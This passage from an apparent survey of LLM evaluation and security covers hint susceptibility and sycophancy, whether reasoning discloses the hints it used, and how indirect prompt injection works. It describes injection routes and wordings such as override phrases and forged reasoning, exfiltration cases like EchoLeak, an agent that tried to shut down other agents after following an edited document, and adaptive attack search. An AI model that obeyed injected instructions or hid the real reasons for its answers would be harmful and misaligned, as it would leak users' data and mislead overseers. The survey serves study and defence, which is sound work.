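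Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. The flips are the right measure for estimating how often a model will be wrong on similar questions, but predicting what it will do on harder questions, where it will be less sure, requires the shift.

### Separating confidence from susceptibility

De Marez and colleagues measure the two things separately. Each of their questions has two options, a correct answer $a$ and a false one $b$, and the *truth margin* is

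$$S = \log P(a) - \log P(b).$$

$S_0$ is the margin without pressure, and $\Delta S$ is the change that the pressure causes, which is negative if the model moves towards the false answer. The model flips to the false answer when $S_0 + \Delta S$ falls below zero. Suppose $\Delta S = -2$. A model that gives the correct answer a 95% probability without pressure goes from a margin of 2.94 to 0.94 and keeps its answer, while a model that starts at 60% goes from 0.41 to −1.59 and flips.

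The margin that remains after pressure is a sum, so the difference between two models divides into a part from their starting margins and a part from their sensitivity:

$$S_t^{(2)} - S_t^{(1)} = \left(S_0^{(2)} - S_0^{(1)}\right) + \left(\Delta S^{(2)} - \Delta S^{(1)}\right).$$

The researchers applied this to 23 pairs of base and chat models, using only the items on which both models in a pair had preferred the truth. The chat models' starting margins were larger than the base models' by a median of 10.75, and the pressure shifted the chat models more, by a median of 2.67. The last section's finding that chat models were no easier or harder to sway holds when shifts are measured relative to the spread of each model's own margins, which is 3.9 times as wide in the chat models. In plain log-odds, the unit that Guo and colleagues use, the chat models were more susceptible.

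The two parts also explain some odd flip rates. When the prompt offered a bribe for the false answer, chat training raised the typical margin after pressure by 7.19, yet the flip rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Chat training prevented flips on 327 items but caused them on 301 others. Only items near the boundary can change the flip rate, and the gains and losses there almost cancelled out. Base models' flip rates also showed no clear relation to size, although the larger model kept the higher margin in 81% of comparisons.

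### Comparing the change with Bayes' rule

That method needs the model's own probabilities, which aren't always available for commercial models. For *BASIL*, Atwell and colleagues instead asked models to state a probability as a percentage. Their tasks involve uncertainty: predicting how a conversation will end, and judging whether an action is moral or whether it is acceptable in a given country. Some of these tasks have no correct answer, so they can't be scored by accuracy or by how often a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

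The model estimates the probability of an outcome $X$ given evidence $E$ in three versions of the prompt. One contains no opinion, one says that a named third party believes $X$ will happen, and one says that the user believes it. The first score, described in the last section, is the extra shift in log-odds when the opinion is the user's rather than the third party's. For Llama 3.2 1B, this score was +1.16 and accounted for the whole shift. GPT-4o-mini shifted by +0.32 when a third party held the opinion and by only another +0.08 when the user did. A test without the third-party condition would have attributed the full +0.40 to pleasing the user.

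Their second score compares the stated probability with one that follows from the model's other estimates. The researchers ask the model how likely $X$ is before the evidence, how likely $E$ is if $X$ is true, and how likely $E$ is if $X$ is false. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}.$$

Suppose a model gives a claim a 40% probability before seeing some evidence, and estimates that the evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, it should then give the claim a probability of 57%. If it answers 50%, it has updated too little. If it moves to 57% because the user voices an opinion, its answer becomes consistent with its estimates, but for a bad reason.

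A user's opinion can affect a model's answers even when the average error barely changes, because increases in some cases offset decreases in others. In the experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5, the user's opinion increased the average error by 0.032 where the model had already moved too far and reduced it by 0.091 where it had moved too little. Over all cases, the change was only 0.004.

A weakness of the benchmark is that $P^*$ reflects $E$ but not the opinion, so a model that sensibly gives some weight to an informed person's view can score worse. The measured error also depends on how researchers ask for the probability. With no opinion in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's error was 0.197 when it stated a percentage and 0.420 when it said how many times out of ten it would call the outcome true.

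### A test on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a simple version of the paired test on three commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They drew 100 questions at random from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They asked each question in three versions: without a hint, with a line saying that the correct option was correct, and with a line saying that a wrong option was correct.

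*Hint adherence* is the share of hinted runs in which the model picks the hinted option, including questions on which it would have picked that option anyway. For right hints it was 99% or 100%. The results for wrong hints were:

| | Claude 4.1 Opus | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence (95% interval) | 0.80 (0.71–0.87) | 0.74 (0.65–0.82) | 0.85 (0.77–0.91) |
| Flips to the hinted option | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
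| Fall in accuracy | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Explanations that mention the hint | 51% | Almost none | Almost none |

Adding a single false line reduced each model's accuracy by well over half. The intervals overlap, so 100 questions are too few to tell which of the three models is the most resistant. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations but followed wrong hints about as often as the others, so mentioning a hint doesn't indicate that a model resists it.

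The wording probably explains much of the effect's size. The line stated the correct answer outright instead of reporting someone's opinion, and it appeared in the same prompt as the question, so a model could reasonably take it as coming from the user. Afolabi and colleagues concede that it may not be surprising for models trained to follow instructions to obey such an explicit hint. A subtler cue had almost no effect on the same questions. After three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, the models wrongly chose B at most 2% of the time. All three models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to their successors.

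### Whether the reasoning discloses the hint

A hint does less harm if someone reading the model's reasoning can see that the answer came from the hint. Researchers measure this with a *disclosure rate*, the share of runs in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint, counting only runs where the hint changed the answer. Many papers call this the faithfulness rate.

Chen and colleagues provided the baseline in 2025. They found, as Young reports, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning tended to be longer when the models didn't disclose the hint, so longer reasoning is not a sign of disclosure. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

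Young's twelve models did better overall. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they disclosed the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation, and the kind of hint mattered more. Disclosure was lowest for the model's supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and the professor's opinion (53.9%), and highest for the grading rule (77.7%) and the stolen answer key (79.4%). Young suggests that training may encourage models to remark on anything that looks like cheating. If so, innocent-looking hints are the hardest to catch. Cornish and Rogers, whose 2025 work Young cites, found a similar split on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

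The disclosure rate covers only the answers that a hint changed, so a model with a high rate can still give many answers whose cause is hidden. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed the hint in 68.3% of its 1,308 changed answers, which leaves about 415 undisclosed. Seed-1.6-Flash disclosed it in 39.7%, but only 612 of its answers changed, which leaves about 369. On the same hinted questions, Qwen3.5-27B therefore had more undisclosed changes despite its much higher disclosure rate.

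Most users read the reply but not the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

People may miss a hint's influence even when they read the model's explanation. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), annotators rated how likely a model's explanations were to change their minds. Half of the explanations came from prompts with an incorrect user suggestion, which the annotators couldn't see. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the two halves.

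### Hints inserted into the reasoning

In the tests described so far, the hint is in the prompt, and a model that doesn't mention it may have used it without writing it down. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that possibility by inserting the hint directly into the model's reasoning. The model then continued from the inserted text as if it had written it.

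The researchers used 50 requests for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein, and the inserted text argued for leaving it out. The plausible version gave a mild argument, for example that propagandists had misused Einstein's name, while the extreme version expressed hatred of humans. These hints point away from an answer instead of towards one, but the test is still paired, with 100 runs per request in each condition. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

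| | Item on list, no hint | Item on list, plausible | Item on list, extreme | Disclosed, plausible | Disclosed, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The first three columns are good evidence that the reasoning text affects the answer rather than just commenting on a decision already made. The other two show that models don't reliably give their real reasons when asked. They usually gave a different, more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

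The disclosure figures are probably somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues count a reply only if it both restates the inserted reason and presents it as the model's own, and they describe the results as lower bounds. The rates also appear to include runs in which the item stayed on the list despite the hint, so there was no omission to explain. For DeepSeek-R1, the item stayed on the list in 43.6% of the runs with a plausible hint. Such runs can't explain why extreme hints produced very little disclosure, since those hints kept the item off the Qwen models' lists more than 90% of the time.

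### How disclosure is scored

Nobody reads ten thousand reasoning texts by hand, so researchers use automatic classifiers. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three of them to the same 10,276 cases:

- A search for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor believes, found disclosure in 74.4% of cases.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the cases that matched no pattern, gave 82.6%.
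- Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the answer depended on the hint, gave 69.7%.

The gap arises mostly because mentioning a hint is different from relying on it. A model might write that a professor favours C, work through the problem, and present C as its own conclusion. The pattern search counts that as disclosure, but a judge looking for dependence may not. For the professor's opinion, the second method found disclosure in 97.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. In 883 cases, only the second method reported disclosure, and in 2 cases only Claude did.

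The choice of classifier also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve under the second method but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* states that the relative rankings are stable, which is hard to reconcile with these changes.

Claude's stricter standard seems closer to what a reader needs to know, but there is no proof that its classifications are correct, because Young compared the classifiers with each other and not with human labels. The three-model panel also received only the first 4,000 characters of each reasoning text, roughly 1,000 tokens of English, although the median length for OLMo-3-7B was 3,818 tokens. The panel could easily have missed a disclosure near the end of a long text.

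Young's reordered options can influence the model's answer but give it no text to mention, so the comparison of disclosure by type of hint excludes them. Answers can also change by chance. If an answer would have changed without the hint, the model has nothing to disclose, but the test wrongly counts not mentioning the hint as a failure.

A classifier that uses the model's activations can sometimes detect information that the text doesn't contain. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), such a classifier beat text-based ones by 15.2 points at detecting when a small Llama-based reasoning model was giving in to the user. With Falcon-H1R, the text-based classifiers did better by 8.7 points. Checking whether the reasoning contained the word "user" was little better than guessing for all of the models.

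### What a test has to report

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate is 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. Young used more explicit hints and different instructions for the judge, and the model itself may have changed in between, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to what. To compare one hint test with another, a reader needs at least the following:

- The exact wording of the hint, its place in the prompt, and the share of targets that were correct.
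- The model version and sampling settings, the number of questions, and the number of runs per question with and without the hint.
- The rate at which answers move to the target without a hint, or with added text that endorses no answer.
- The target's starting probability and the shift in log-odds, next to any flip rate or fall in accuracy.
- The rule for keeping or dropping questions, and whether every model faced the same ones.
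- For disclosure, the number of changed answers, the text examined (reasoning or reply), the full instructions to the judge, and the result from at least one other classifier.

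## How instructions hidden in outside content redirect an agent

### One injection from start to finish

A hint changes a model's answer, whereas an injected instruction can change what an agent does next. Suppose the shopper's assistant can fetch web pages, search the shopper's inbox and send email. Someone has added a line to the blender page telling AI assistants to forward the reader's latest order confirmation to an outside address. The run could then go as follows:

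1. The shopper asks which blender is better.
2. The assistant calls the tool that fetches the page.
3. The tool returns the page's text, including the added line.
4. The assistant searches the inbox for order confirmations, although the shopper's question doesn't require it.
5. The assistant emails the newest confirmation to the outside address.
6. The assistant writes a sensible comparison of the blenders, and the run ends.

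The shopper gets a useful answer, but their name and home address go to a stranger. The first wrong action is the inbox search, which looks harmless by itself because assistants often search inboxes.

He and colleagues call whatever a tool returns an *observation*, written $o$. If an attacker has added an instruction, the tool returns a contaminated observation $o'$, which contains the injected text alongside the original data. Once the run is over, two yes/no tests describe how it went. $\Phi_u$ is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 if it didn't, and $\Phi_{adv}$ is the same for the attacker's task. There are four possible results:

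| $\Phi_u$ | $\Phi_{adv}$ | What happens to the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Gets the comparison and loses nothing |
| 1 | 1 | Gets the comparison, and the confirmation leaks |
| 0 | 1 | Gets no comparison, and the confirmation leaks |
| 0 | 0 | Gets no comparison and loses nothing |

The run above scores 1 on both the user's test and the attacker's, so the shopper has no reason to suspect anything. An agent that halts as soon as it reads the added line scores 0 on both, because it doesn't send the email but also doesn't tell the shopper which blender to buy. To score 1 on the user's test and 0 on the attacker's, an agent has to notice that something in $o'$ is wrong and work out which part to ignore.

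### Where the instruction can come from

An attacker needs to write somewhere that the agent will read. The main places differ in who can write there, what the user sees and how long the effect lasts:

| Route | Who can write there | Does the user see it? | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, and anyone whose adverts, listings or comments the site publishes | Usually not | One run, but every new visit repeats it until the page changes |
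| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The message, but not hidden text in it | One run, and again whenever the agent retrieves the message |
| Shared document | Anyone with editing rights | Only if they open it after the edit | As long as the agent keeps consulting the document |
| Tool description | Whoever publishes the tool | Rarely | Every run in which the tool is available |
| Stored memory | Usually the agent itself, after reading someone else's text | Only if they inspect the memory | Across sessions, until someone deletes the entry |
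| Image or pop-up | Whoever supplies the picture, page or advert | A pop-up, if they are watching; faint text in an image, probably not | One run, or as long as it stays on screen |

Web pages are the best-measured route. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, plus results from two services that scan internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 injections, of which 13,483 were invisible to a human visitor. About half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends ahead of the page, so an agent that reads only the page's text would never receive them. Others were in comments in the page's code, or in text that was tiny, matched its background or sat behind another element. In the main crawl, the site's own operator wrote 81% of the injections. 18% were in material that the site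 published for other people, such as job adverts, and fewer than 2% were in visitors' comments.

The way an agent processes a page before the model reads it can make hidden text more effective. Many agents first convert the page to plain text, which can keep the hidden words but remove the markup that showed they were hidden. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages in several formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% with the full HTML. A fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error because some pages were too long for the models, but excluding those runs raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%.

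An attacker needs even less access to use email than to use a web page, because they can send the text straight to the victim. Gibney used hidden text to take over an unprotected email summariser in a laboratory test, published in August 2026 as *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection can also work without any direct input from the user. This could happen with an agent that processes incoming mail automatically.

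An attacker who can edit a shared document can change its instructions after an agent has come to rely on it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) recounts a case that Shapira and colleagues documented, in which someone other than its owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution". The agent's memory file linked to the constitution, an online document that outsiders could edit. Later edits added "holidays" with prescribed customs, which the agent followed by trying to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails.

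An injection stored in an agent's memory can affect later sessions. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint with a travel assistant that remembers booking preferences. The assistant's browser tool fetched a page designed to rank well in search results, and the assistant saved hidden text from the page to its memory as a fact. When a user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended the attacker's fake travel company. This could happen even if that user had never visited the page.

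Tool descriptions are harder to treat as data. An agent has to follow a tool's description to call the tool correctly, so it can't ignore every instruction that comes from outside. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make the same point in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* about memory and *skills* (files that teach an agent a procedure), both of which contain instructions by design.

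Agents that operate a screen take screenshots as input, so any legible text in a picture or pop-up becomes part of that input. Agents that can't see pictures may still read an image's alternative text, which describes it to blind users, and Khodayari and colleagues found injections there too.

### How attackers word the instruction

Wherever it appears, the injected text has to get priority over what the user asked for. Attackers mostly try to achieve this in one of four ways, and often combine them:

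- An *open override* tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions and do something else.
- *Role imitation* makes the text look as if it came from the user, the developer or the model's own reasoning.
- A *false completion* states that the user's task is already finished, which makes the attacker's task look like the next one.
- A *false requirement* presents the attacker's action as a step that the user's task depends on, or as company policy.

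The same wording can make an attack succeed more often on one model and less often on another. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested instructions hidden in invisible characters, with and without an open override phrase. Adding the override lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet. A plausible reason for the drops is that developers have trained their models on override phrases, which have been public since 2022.

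*Hidden in Memory* (2026) compared wordings for planting false memories. With an explicit request to save something, the average injection rate was 97.5% for GPT-5.4, 95.8% for Kimi K2.6 and 24.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With an indirect wording, the rates were 8.3%, 3.3% and 0%. The structure around the words made much less difference. Apparently, the requested action has to be clear for an injection to work, even if its purpose is disguised.

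OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. Its example is an email that external researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's friendly follow-up about a restructuring and lists routine human-resources tasks, one of which is to find an employee's name and address. Further down, it says that the recipient's assistant is fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles and should submit the details to a "compliance validation system", which belongs to the attacker.

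The attack worked 50% of the time in testing. The user had asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and to check every source that might have information about the new-employee process. That request gave the assistant a reason to do roughly what the email proposed, and the attack might have worked less often with a narrower request. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs the 50% figure is based on, and it publishes no data on the trend towards social engineering.

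Khodayari and colleagues, by contrast, classified 99% of the injections they found on the open web as direct attempts to replace the model's task. But they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, so they would probably have missed an email like OpenAI's example. They also counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, whereas OpenAI is describing attacks that work. Both reports could be right if direct attempts are common but mostly fail.

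### Why models comply

The oldest explanation for prompt injection is that models confuse instructions with data, because nothing enforces a boundary between the two. *The Framing Gap* (2026), which tested agents that held a secret while reading untrusted pages, attributes the leaks it observed to this confusion. The injections' success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the wording, averaging 52%. The missing boundary explains why an injection can work at all, but not why some wordings always work and others never do.

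Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to role confusion, in which a model gives more weight to a text's style than to its tags. To test this, they added forged reasoning to an injection. The forgery imitated the target model's own reasoning and concluded that the model should comply. The agent had to summarise a web page while it had access to a file of secrets. When the page contained only a fake user command, most models uploaded the file in 0% to 2% of runs, and one did so in 26%. Adding the forged reasoning raised the upload rates to between 56% and 70%.

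Two results from Ye and colleagues are good evidence that the argument in the forged reasoning mattered little to its success. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When another model rephrased the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%, although the rephrasing may have altered more than style. Both results come from jailbreaks, in which a user made harmful requests in a chat, and an agent reading a web page could weigh arguments differently.

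Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian study requests that imitate no role and would be perfectly proper if the facts were as stated. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. Each pair shared the same text except for one clause, which in one version claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply. The user either asked the assistant only to summarise the emails, in which case it should send nothing, or asked it to reply and confirm receipt. Llama 3.3 70B sent an email in the following shares of cases:

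| User's request | Neutral email | Email claiming authority |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise only | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| Reply to confirm | 97.3% | 97.7% |

The model sent an unauthorised reply about half the time even when the email contained no override or fake tag. Adding a false claim of authority raised the rate by only 4 points, so the claim doesn't explain most of the failures. The rate without it may be high partly because some of the neutral emails said an automatic reply would be fine, which the model could easily have taken as an invitation. The model is also an older one, and newer models may be better at keeping to what the user asked for.

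The same model sent nothing in a test with 4,300 conventional injections written for a public contest. This is the paper's sharpest contrast between recognisable injections and requests that look like work, but the comparison isn't clean because the prompt in the contest test also told the model to flag suspicious content. A version of the model that its developers had trained to resist injections sent more unauthorised replies than the original, at rates of 88.2% for emails claiming authority and 85.1% for neutral ones. This suggests that failing to separate instructions from data isn't the whole problem, since the training should have helped with that.

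Two detectors that read only the email, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could barely tell the versions apart. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One would expect this if the clause is wrong only because of what the user had authorised, which is not in the email.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examined the activations of two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, when they received the same command in two settings. In one, the user asked the model to carry out the command. In the other, the user asked for a summary of a note that contained it. A classifier reading the activations told the settings apart with an AUROC of about 0.92, even after the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and the right answer. A classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

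So these models do register whether a command is there to be obeyed. Differences in the prompts explain most of the apparent conflict with Ye and colleagues. In Yu and colleagues' test, the user's message accurately stated what the command was for. In the role-confusion tests, only the tags indicated this, and the style of the text suggested a different role. A model that infers roles from wording would do well in the first case and badly in the second.

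Yu and colleagues then edited the activations. A model processes its input in layers, and in the 7-billion-parameter model a classifier could identify role well before that information had much effect on behaviour. Edits along the direction that separates instructions from data never changed which tool the model chose at layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Both prompts in this test were genuine user requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation. Since the edits switched one legitimate tool for another, the direction must carry more than role at the later layers.

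They also used recorded attacks on an agent in a simulated Slack workspace, copying the model's internal state just before its next action from one run into another. When they copied the state from a hijacked run into runs that had resisted, the agent carried out the attacker's task in 65.4% of cases, compared with 5.6% for a random change. Copying in the other direction lowered the rate in hijacked runs to 15.2%. This places the change of course late in the processing that leads to the next action. But a copied state carries everything the model had computed, including the trusted-sounding style and the plausible story, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Edits fitted to one source of text, such as Slack messages, also worked poorly on others, such as stored memory, which is evidence against a single internal mechanism for obeying injections.

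None of these studies tests all three explanations on the same model and attacks. The most reasonable reading is that the missing boundary makes every injection possible, that role-like wording explains many of the successful ones, and that plausible requests would remain a problem even if models identified every role correctly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Even if an agent correctly identifies the email as the source of that claim, it still has to decide whether to believe it.

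They argue from cases like this that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. Any action is appropriate under some set of facts, and an attacker can claim those facts are true. If the agent believes the claim, the attack works, and if it rejects all such claims, it also rejects the true ones. The argument is informal and assumes the agent can't check the claim. An agent that can look up the approval in a system the sender can't write to doesn't have to rely on the email. The argument also implies only that some attacks would get through, not how many a good policy would stop.

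### What scans of the web have found

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and Forcepoint both published evidence of injections on live websites in the same week of April 2026. Google searched for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Google then had its Gemini model classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, advice on how to summarise the page, attempts to rank higher in AI search, or attempts to keep AI crawlers away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google thought these were crude and unlikely to succeed.

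Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive also leaves out most social media.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written by Sewani for Forcepoint, describes ten live pages. One contained instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, another a command to delete files, and a third a fake system message directing agents to a site's administration page. Sewani regards the pages as proof that attackers are actively using the technique, but he shows only the text on them, not any agent acting on it. Several look more like jokes or self-promotion, such as a request for a poem about corn and an instruction that AI summaries credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows. A page supposedly meant to steal a secret key also contains an instruction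 not to reveal "the flag", the term hacking contests use for the hidden prize.

Khodayari and colleagues report the counts that Google left out, though for a different period. They found injections on 9,676 pages in their main crawl, or about 8 in every million addresses. Across all their sources, 8,469 injections were meant to make the model produce garbage, 4,093 to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to steal data. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection then.

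These injections rarely worked in the summarising test. Commercial models with undisclosed sizes followed them in 0.6% of runs, while small open models followed them in up to 8% when they received plain text. In six runs, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test measured how often they gave a wrong reply, not how often an agent would have done damage.

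Some cases are more purposeful. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its own collection. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, it included 22 techniques and what Unit 42 called the first observed use of an injection to get an advert past an AI reviewer. That attacker had an obvious commercial motive and knew that a model would read the page.

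### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The theft in the shopper's case required an inbox with something worth stealing, a page that a stranger could edit, and a tool that could send data to the stranger. *The Framing Gap* identifies this combination as the hazard in agents generally, and Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta". Each part is ordinary and useful by itself. If an assistant reads the inbox but never sees outside text, the attacker can't give it instructions. If it reads web pages but holds nothing private, the attacker can corrupt its answer but has nothing to steal. If it reads both the inbox and web pages but can't send anything out, the attacker can't get the order confirmation.

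An agent can leak data without an email tool, which is easy to overlook. Opening a web address can reveal data contained in the address itself, because the server at the other end records what it receives. OpenAI analyses its own products by looking for a *source*, through which an attacker can influence the system, and a *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. It lists following a link as a possible sink.

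EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) combined all three parts in a commercial product. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve that email together with confidential files and follow the instructions in it. An image that loaded automatically carried the data out in its address. A paper on the flaw, cited in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

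In a later case, the untrusted input was a faked click. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports July research by the company Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could fake a user's click to start one of the assistant's built-in tasks, which could read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The user first had to install the attacker's extension. If the user had also let the assistant act without asking, it read the data silently.

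How vulnerable an agent is depends on the product as well as the model. In *The Framing Gap*, a model that leaked the secret in up to 100% of trials through OpenAI's API leaked nothing in 48 trials inside ChatGPT. The researchers couldn't tell what caused the difference, and 48 trials without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of around 6%.

An agent can also do harm without access to private data or a way to send it out. To make an agent delete files or make a payment, an attacker needs only untrusted content that the agent reads and a tool powerful enough to do it, so restricting its access to private data doesn't prevent either. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nassi and colleagues in which an email invitation could expose a target's location and data and also turn on a boiler.

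## How an adaptive attacker searches for an attack that works

### Average success and best-found success

Most injections on the open web fail when a model reads them, but a thief who wants the shopper's order confirmation can discard the failures and needs only one attack that works. A test with a fixed attack set therefore measures something different from a test with an adaptive attacker.

Suppose testers have $n$ cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, and let $s_i(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ achieves the goal in case $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. With a fixed list $L$ of $m$ attacks, the testers run every attack in every case and take the average:

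$$\text{ASR}_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a\in L}s_i(a).$$

An adaptive attacker gets a budget of $B$ attempts per case, and a case counts as broken if any attempt works:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A_i(B)}s_i(a).$$

Here $A_i(B)$ is the set of attacks that the search tries in case $i$ before the budget runs out.

In a made-up example, a tester runs 100 listed attacks against an agent in each of 50 cases. Ninety-nine of the attacks fail in every case, and the hundredth works in 20 cases. The fixed score is 20 successes in 5,000 runs, or 0.4%. An attacker who notices the hundredth attack rewrites it for the other 30 cases and finds a version that works in 25 of them. The adaptive score is 45 of the 50 cases, or 90%.

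Part of that gap comes from averaging, because the hundredth attack alone has an ASR of 40%. To account for the averaging, He and colleagues report a *worst-case ASR*, the highest rate that any one of several attacks reaches. The rest of the gap, from 40% to 90%, comes from the search.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, compared original and revised injections against seven agents that browse the web, on 1,024 tasks. Each case began with an injection from their collection, most of which came from live websites, and a program then revised it for up to 64 attempts in total. The original injections worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the revised ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 0.49% to 65.23%. Some of that rise comes from having up to 64 chances per task instead of one. But even if every attempt had an independent 0.49%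 chance of working, 64 attempts would succeed on only about 27% of tasks.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

He and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "adaptive" in two ways. In machine learning, it usually describes a *defence-adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. In security, it usually describes an *iterative-adaptive attacker*, who queries the target repeatedly and revises the attack after each result.

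An attacker can be defence-adaptive or iterative-adaptive without being both. Someone who reads a filter's documentation and writes a single email to get past it is only defence-adaptive. A program that keeps rewording an email until a version gets through, with no information about whether there is a filter, is only iterative-adaptive.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much knowledge of a defence adds to iteration alone, using one published defence. Their automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew its design and code. Security researchers normally assume that attackers have such knowledge, because a system shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

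### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the target model:

- *Weights.* The attacker has the model itself and can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. Anyone has this access to a model whose developer publishes the weights.
- *Output scores.* The attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens.
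- *Text only.* The attacker sees what the model writes and nothing else.

Someone attacking a commercial agent can usually see only the text it produces, but seeing more of that text can help. In the Google DeepMind study *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading the target's reasoning helps an attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden, and in 61% when the attacker could read it.

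Attackers also differ in how much they know about the user's request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) separates *single-task* attacks, written for a request the attacker knows exactly, from *universal* attacks, which have to work whatever the user asks. The blender page's author is somewhere in between, because visitors will probably ask about blenders but the author can't know their exact request.

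### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a single loop. An attacker who wants the shopper's assistant to forward an order confirmation would run it like this:

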